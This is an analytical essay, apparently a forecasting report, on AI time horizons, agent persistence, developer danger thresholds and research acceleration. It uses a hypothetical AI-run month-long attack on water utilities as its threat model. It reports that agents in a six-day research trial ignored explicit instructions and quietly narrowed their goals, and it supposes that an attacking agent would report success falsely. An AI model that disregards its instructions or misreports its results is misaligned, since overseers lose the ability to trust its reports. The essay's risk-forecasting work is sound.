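Epoch AI has also tested the newest models on real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad average of benchmarks. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short in an ordinary job at a small research organisation.

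### Six days on an open question

Short tasks can't show whether an agent will change direction after several days without progress. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested this more directly in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to list the papers' main research questions. They then gave agents these questions, thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power, and six days to produce their own papers.

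The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as an existing study without seeing that study. The agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. In the main runs, which used Claude Opus 4.8, the agents managed the engineering, but the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

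The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly rejected them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to request an AI review of their work and how long the paper could be.

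Those AI reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in the same direction. As in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the agents had the information they needed but didn't act on it.

Both runs ended hours before the deadline with more than half of the budget for model use unspent, even though the agents could monitor their spending and the researchers had encouraged them to use the money. METR's tasks seldom require an agent to manage a limited budget, so its time horizons are unlikely to reflect this weakness.

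The agents kept working for days by settling for an easier goal instead of finding another way to reach the original one. An agent that did this in the water-utility campaign might lose access to the main control systems, spend the rest of the month on an unimportant office computer, and report success.

The test has serious limits. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' versions. They may also have preferred their own approach to other reasonable ones. The researchers have argued publicly against forecasts of explosive AI progress. Because this could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study, they included collaborators with other views. Those collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or committed so strongly to an early conclusion that they couldn't use criticism.

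A reader of the essay suggested that some of the failures, such as spending too little and stopping too early, may come from the software that ran the agents. A better program could show an agent how much time and money remained, or prevent it from finishing early. Writing a program that detects when a line of research has stopped being promising would be harder. If the reader is right, developers could fix part of the problem without improving the model, but the failure to backtrack might last longer.

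Newer models may also do better. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run on AISI's hardest simulated network. But an agent breaking into a network quickly learns whether a password works or a program has given it access, while an agent doing research may spend days on an idea before it sees any sign that the idea is bad. The campaign against the utilities would involve both kinds of problem, because the agent could easily check whether it controlled a computer but not whether its plan for the month still made sense.

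Vending-Bench also tests decisions whose results arrive late, by having models run a simulated business. Its models got stuck in loops, whereas the research agents kept producing plausible but misdirected work. Such work is harder to notice from outside than a loop, and an agent that doesn't notice the problem has no reason to change its plan.

### Fifty workflows and one engineer

Agents have completed much larger projects when someone could specify the whole result in advance. One example is a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting a program means rebuilding it for a different language or system while keeping its behavior the same. About 50 automated sequences of AI runs completed the port in 11 days while one engineer supervised.

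Among large projects, ports are unusually well suited to AI agents. The old program shows what the new one should do, so an agent can run both and compare the results. The goal stays the same throughout, and a mistake in one part usually does no permanent damage to the others. Engineers can also divide the work along the existing boundaries in the code, which avoids much of the planning that Cotra expects to limit agents on large projects.

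It is less clear that any AI system pursued a goal for 11 days. If the 50 workflows had run one after another without a break, each would have lasted about five hours on average. They could have lasted longer if many ran at once, but each might still have had only a narrow task. The port could therefore have required only single-step competence, repeated many times.

The 11 days count as one long episode only if software, not the engineer, decided what to do next. "Supervising" could describe either case, or a mixture in which the software handled routine failures and the engineer changed the plan when something unexpected happened.

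Even if software made those decisions, the port would be weak evidence about whether AI could carry out a month-long attack. The system would have persisted and recovered from errors in individual parts, but it might never have had to reconsider the plan, because success always meant matching the old program. An attacker facing the water utilities' defenders would not have such a stable target.

Long runs of repetitive work are even weaker evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal for a long time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes robots that made 778 successful folds across nine types of garment, with a success rate of 99.1%. Each garment was a new short task, and a bad fold didn't affect the next one. The developers found that the remaining failures came from rare situations that appeared only after many repetitions.

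By October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents were together doing about 46 hours of work per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. By the middle of the month, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once. People still provided most of the direction. In the company's September data, agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

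AI systems may be starting to contribute important research ideas. Infobae reports that researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra attributed all its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. In each case, a researcher recognised that the suggestion was good.

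We would need to know the longest stretch in which no person changed the plan to tell whether an 11-day project required an agent to pursue a goal for 11 days. If the engineer redirected the work every morning, that stretch was one day, however many workflows were running. OpenAI's data come closer to measuring this because they record whether a person had to intervene. In September, OpenAI reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*.

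## What did forecasters and developers expect, and what do the trends imply?

Most biology experts didn't expect AI to match a leading team of virologists on a written test until the 2030s, but a model did so within months. Forecasts of how long AI could work on its own were closer, with some too high and others too low. Current trends don't give a firm date for when AI will be able to pursue goals over weeks. Depending on the measure, AI could finish a 40-hour task by August 2026 or not until 2029.

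### A forecast five years too late

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* described a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper that presents the study, the median respondent thought it would be after 2030 before AI outperformed the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

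The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI with human teams. They found that OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists as of April 2025, only months after the survey. Much of the error therefore probably came from misjudging what models could already do, not how fast they would improve.

The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists by early 2026. AI met that condition, so by the experts' figures the risk should now be 1.5%.

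Later forecasts didn't follow that reasoning. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people after August 2025, when o3's result was already known. The respondents' median estimate was 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The samples differed, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

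It may show how hard it is to forecast from an unlikely condition. Someone who thinks AI won't match the virologists until after 2030 has to imagine why it did so by 2026, and may picture AI advancing much faster at everything, which would be more dangerous. But o3 matched the virologists while it was still a weak agent by 2026 standards.

The experts also thought the danger depended heavily on the other stages of a plan. Their median risk estimate was 1.25% for a case in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their leading models proprietary and guarded them against misuse, and sellers of synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

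### Expecting too much of novices

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial in which novices worked for eight weeks with or without AI. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with records of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict how many of the novices would complete the core sequence.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
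|---|---|---|
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual results, but there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. People who do this work every day may underestimate how hard it is for a beginner.

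When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

Those figures may be too cautious. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants, and people who have just overestimated something may overcorrect.

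Forecasters greatly underestimated what AI knew about laboratory work and overestimated how much that knowledge would help beginners. Neither survey covered trained people who are stuck on one stage, the case that matters most for a decisive step.

### Forecasts of sustained work

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. If that trend continued, they would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours.

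Cotra abandoned the forecast a month later, as she explained on Planned Obsolescence, because METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

If horizons doubled every four months from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March, they passed 24 hours around June, half a year before Cotra's original date. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, which is roughly Cotra's 80th percentile. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in early September would grow to about 85 hours by the end of December. Cotra's January forecast was clearly too low, though her February forecast may turn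 out slightly too high.

AI Futures Project made the opposite error in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very fast progress. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the scenario had AI completing months-long software tasks by late 2026 and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027. Two months of work is about 334 hours, roughly three doublings more than a working week. If the scenario and METR's measurement refer to similar success rates, the scenario is about a year too early. The group has since updated its forecasts.

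If the virology test counts as the single step, forecasters underestimated AI's progress on that step more than its progress on persistence. The experts expected to wait more than five years for a result that took months. Cotra expected her result to take nearly a year and it took about five months, but she was forecasting only a year ahead and had a trend to extend, so her forecast was less likely to be far off. If the step instead means helping someone succeed in a laboratory, the novice trial shows that forecasters expected too much.

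### The order in which models reached danger thresholds

AI developers' judgements are another record of which ability came first. OpenAI's framework has "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds in each area. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and a separate one for AI research.

| Date | Judgement | What the threshold covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats |
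| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Automating attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| June 2026 | Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5 has not reached CB-2, though it treats its leading models as reaching CB-1 | CB-1: significant help with known weapons for people with basic training. CB-2: significant help with novel weapons |
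| September 2026 | OpenAI judges GPT-6 Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| November 2026 | Anthropic says it has met its AI research threshold | Doubling the pace of progress, with AI responsible for a substantial part |

The table seems at first to support the view that AI will master a single catastrophic step before it can pursue goals over weeks. An AI can help a novice with known biological threats just by answering questions, and the biology threshold came more than a year before the thresholds for the most serious cyberattacks and for AI research.

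However, these dates mark when a company decided to take precautions, which can be well before anyone shows that a model has the ability. OpenAI had no definite evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity to be cautious. The novice trial, run the same summer as the biology decision, found no clear benefit from AI on the core sequence.

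OpenAI's biology threshold, helping a novice with a known threat, is also much easier to reach than its cyber threshold, breaking into well-protected critical systems. If OpenAI had set the biology threshold at helping experts with novel threats and the cyber threshold at helping novices with known attacks, models might have reached the cyber threshold first.

The two cyber thresholds are also limited evidence about which ability comes first. A model can reach either one by finding and exploiting flaws or by carrying out whole attacks, so reaching a threshold doesn't by itself show whether the model has mastered a decisive step, a campaign or both.

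### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up AI research a great deal without long-horizon agency, even though research projects last for months.

METR studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, using internal data and about 15 interviews. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the rate of progress in the year from October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

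METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. These views are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without increasing its training compute any faster.

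Anthropic employees reported much larger effects. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. The employees may have been right about their own tasks, but the company's progress only doubled, perhaps because experiments and decisions still took time.

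The speed-up surprised several people who follow AI closely. Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, because some of the strongest evidence comes from models Anthropic has not released.

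Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous work. Like the criminal group with its missing exploit, the researchers pursued their goal for months while AI did pieces of the work. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

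Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

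### Did Anthropic reach its threshold?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's AI research threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the earlier pace of progress. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and continuing the trend seems likely to accelerate progress even more.

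In an August risk report covering the period up to July 15, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR said publicly that the published version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

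METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had reached the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking it had not. After reading METR's later study, Cotra said the company appeared to have crossed it already.

On November 9, Anthropic said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

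By the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished, so waiting for proof would mean responding late. But a judgement based on expected models is hard to check, and Anthropic hasn't said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

The available measurements can't show whether the rate of progress had doubled. METR's interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8 times, and METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 10% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would be 1.7 times instead of 1.9.

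Which of the two conditions Anthropic relied on matters more for the order of the two abilities. Replacing every researcher would require AI that could pursue goals for weeks, and Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. But the pace of progress can double while people still plan the work. The November announcement is therefore not evidence that long-horizon agency arrived two months after OpenAI's Critical cyber designation.

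### When can AI finish a 40-hour task?

If an agent has a time horizon of h hours and horizons double every D months, the time until an agent can finish a 40-hour task is

D × log₂(40 / h) months.

Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. Going from 16 to 40 hours takes 1.32 doublings, or 5.3 months at one doubling every four months, so the horizon would reach 40 hours in August 2026. The table shows the same calculation for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon and for the two horizons estimated from OpenAI's own research tasks. It uses three doubling times, which are METR's latest estimate, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, and a round four months.

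| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks at 50% success: 16 hours in March 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| METR's tasks at 80% success: 4 hours in March 2026 | March 2027 | April 2027 | February 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 50% success: 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 | January 2028 | March 2028 | March 2029 |
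| OpenAI's tasks at 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | December 2028 | March 2029 | January 2031 |

Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months delays the date by 4 to 25 months, depending on the row. Changing the measure from the first row to the last delays it by at least 28 months, whatever the doubling time. The date when AI will finish a week's work therefore depends more on what counts as finishing than on the growth rate, so it makes sense to settle that definition first.

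The first row agrees with Faisal's report on GPT-6 Astra, but partly by luck, because the starting value was uncertain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for that value. At a doubling every four months, the lower end would give December 2026, while the upper end would mean that Mythos Preview could already do it in March. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were estimated to take 16 hours or longer, and METR warned against extrapolating from results in that range.

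Other methods gave higher values for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's internal index predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's estimated rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 2.86 doublings over Opus 4.6, which gives 87 hours. It also notes that, in Anthropic's tests, the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. Whether the model had already passed the 40-hour mark therefore depends on the method used.

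The table is based on the assumption that every horizon grows at the same rate, which may be wrong. If the 80% horizon estimated from OpenAI's data kept growing as slowly as it did from March to October, it would double about every 19 months and wouldn't reach 40 hours until around the start of 2038. But that trend is too sensitive to small changes in the data to be a sound basis for a forecast. If agents had completed two percentage points fewer of the longer tasks in October, the same method would give a date around the end of 2030.

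Progress could also speed up. If METR's finding at Anthropic applied to every horizon, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about 2.1 months, and even the last row would reach 40 hours in January 2028. This is a bold assumption, because METR measured one company's index of well-specified tasks, while the last row covers ordinary work at another company.

The first row matters most for an attacker who needs only one working exploit and can test it privately. Rows nearer the last are more relevant to someone who wants AI to run a whole campaign unsupervised. At a four-month doubling time, the first and last rows are 31 months apart, so there could be a long gap between the two abilities even if all the horizons grow at the same pace.

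### Why a 40-hour task is not a goal held for weeks

Going from a 40-hour week to METR's 167-hour month takes another 2.1 doublings, or a little over eight months at the four-month rate. That would move the first row from August 2026 to about May 2027 and the last from March 2029 to late 2029.

Even then, the agent might finish the month of human work in a day or two, before other people had done much to change the situation. More computing power doesn't let the agent find out any sooner how a water company's staff will respond to an intrusion.

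An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of four week-long stages would complete all four only about 6% of the time, unless it could recover from a failed stage. The agents in the six-day research experiment showed little sign of that ability.
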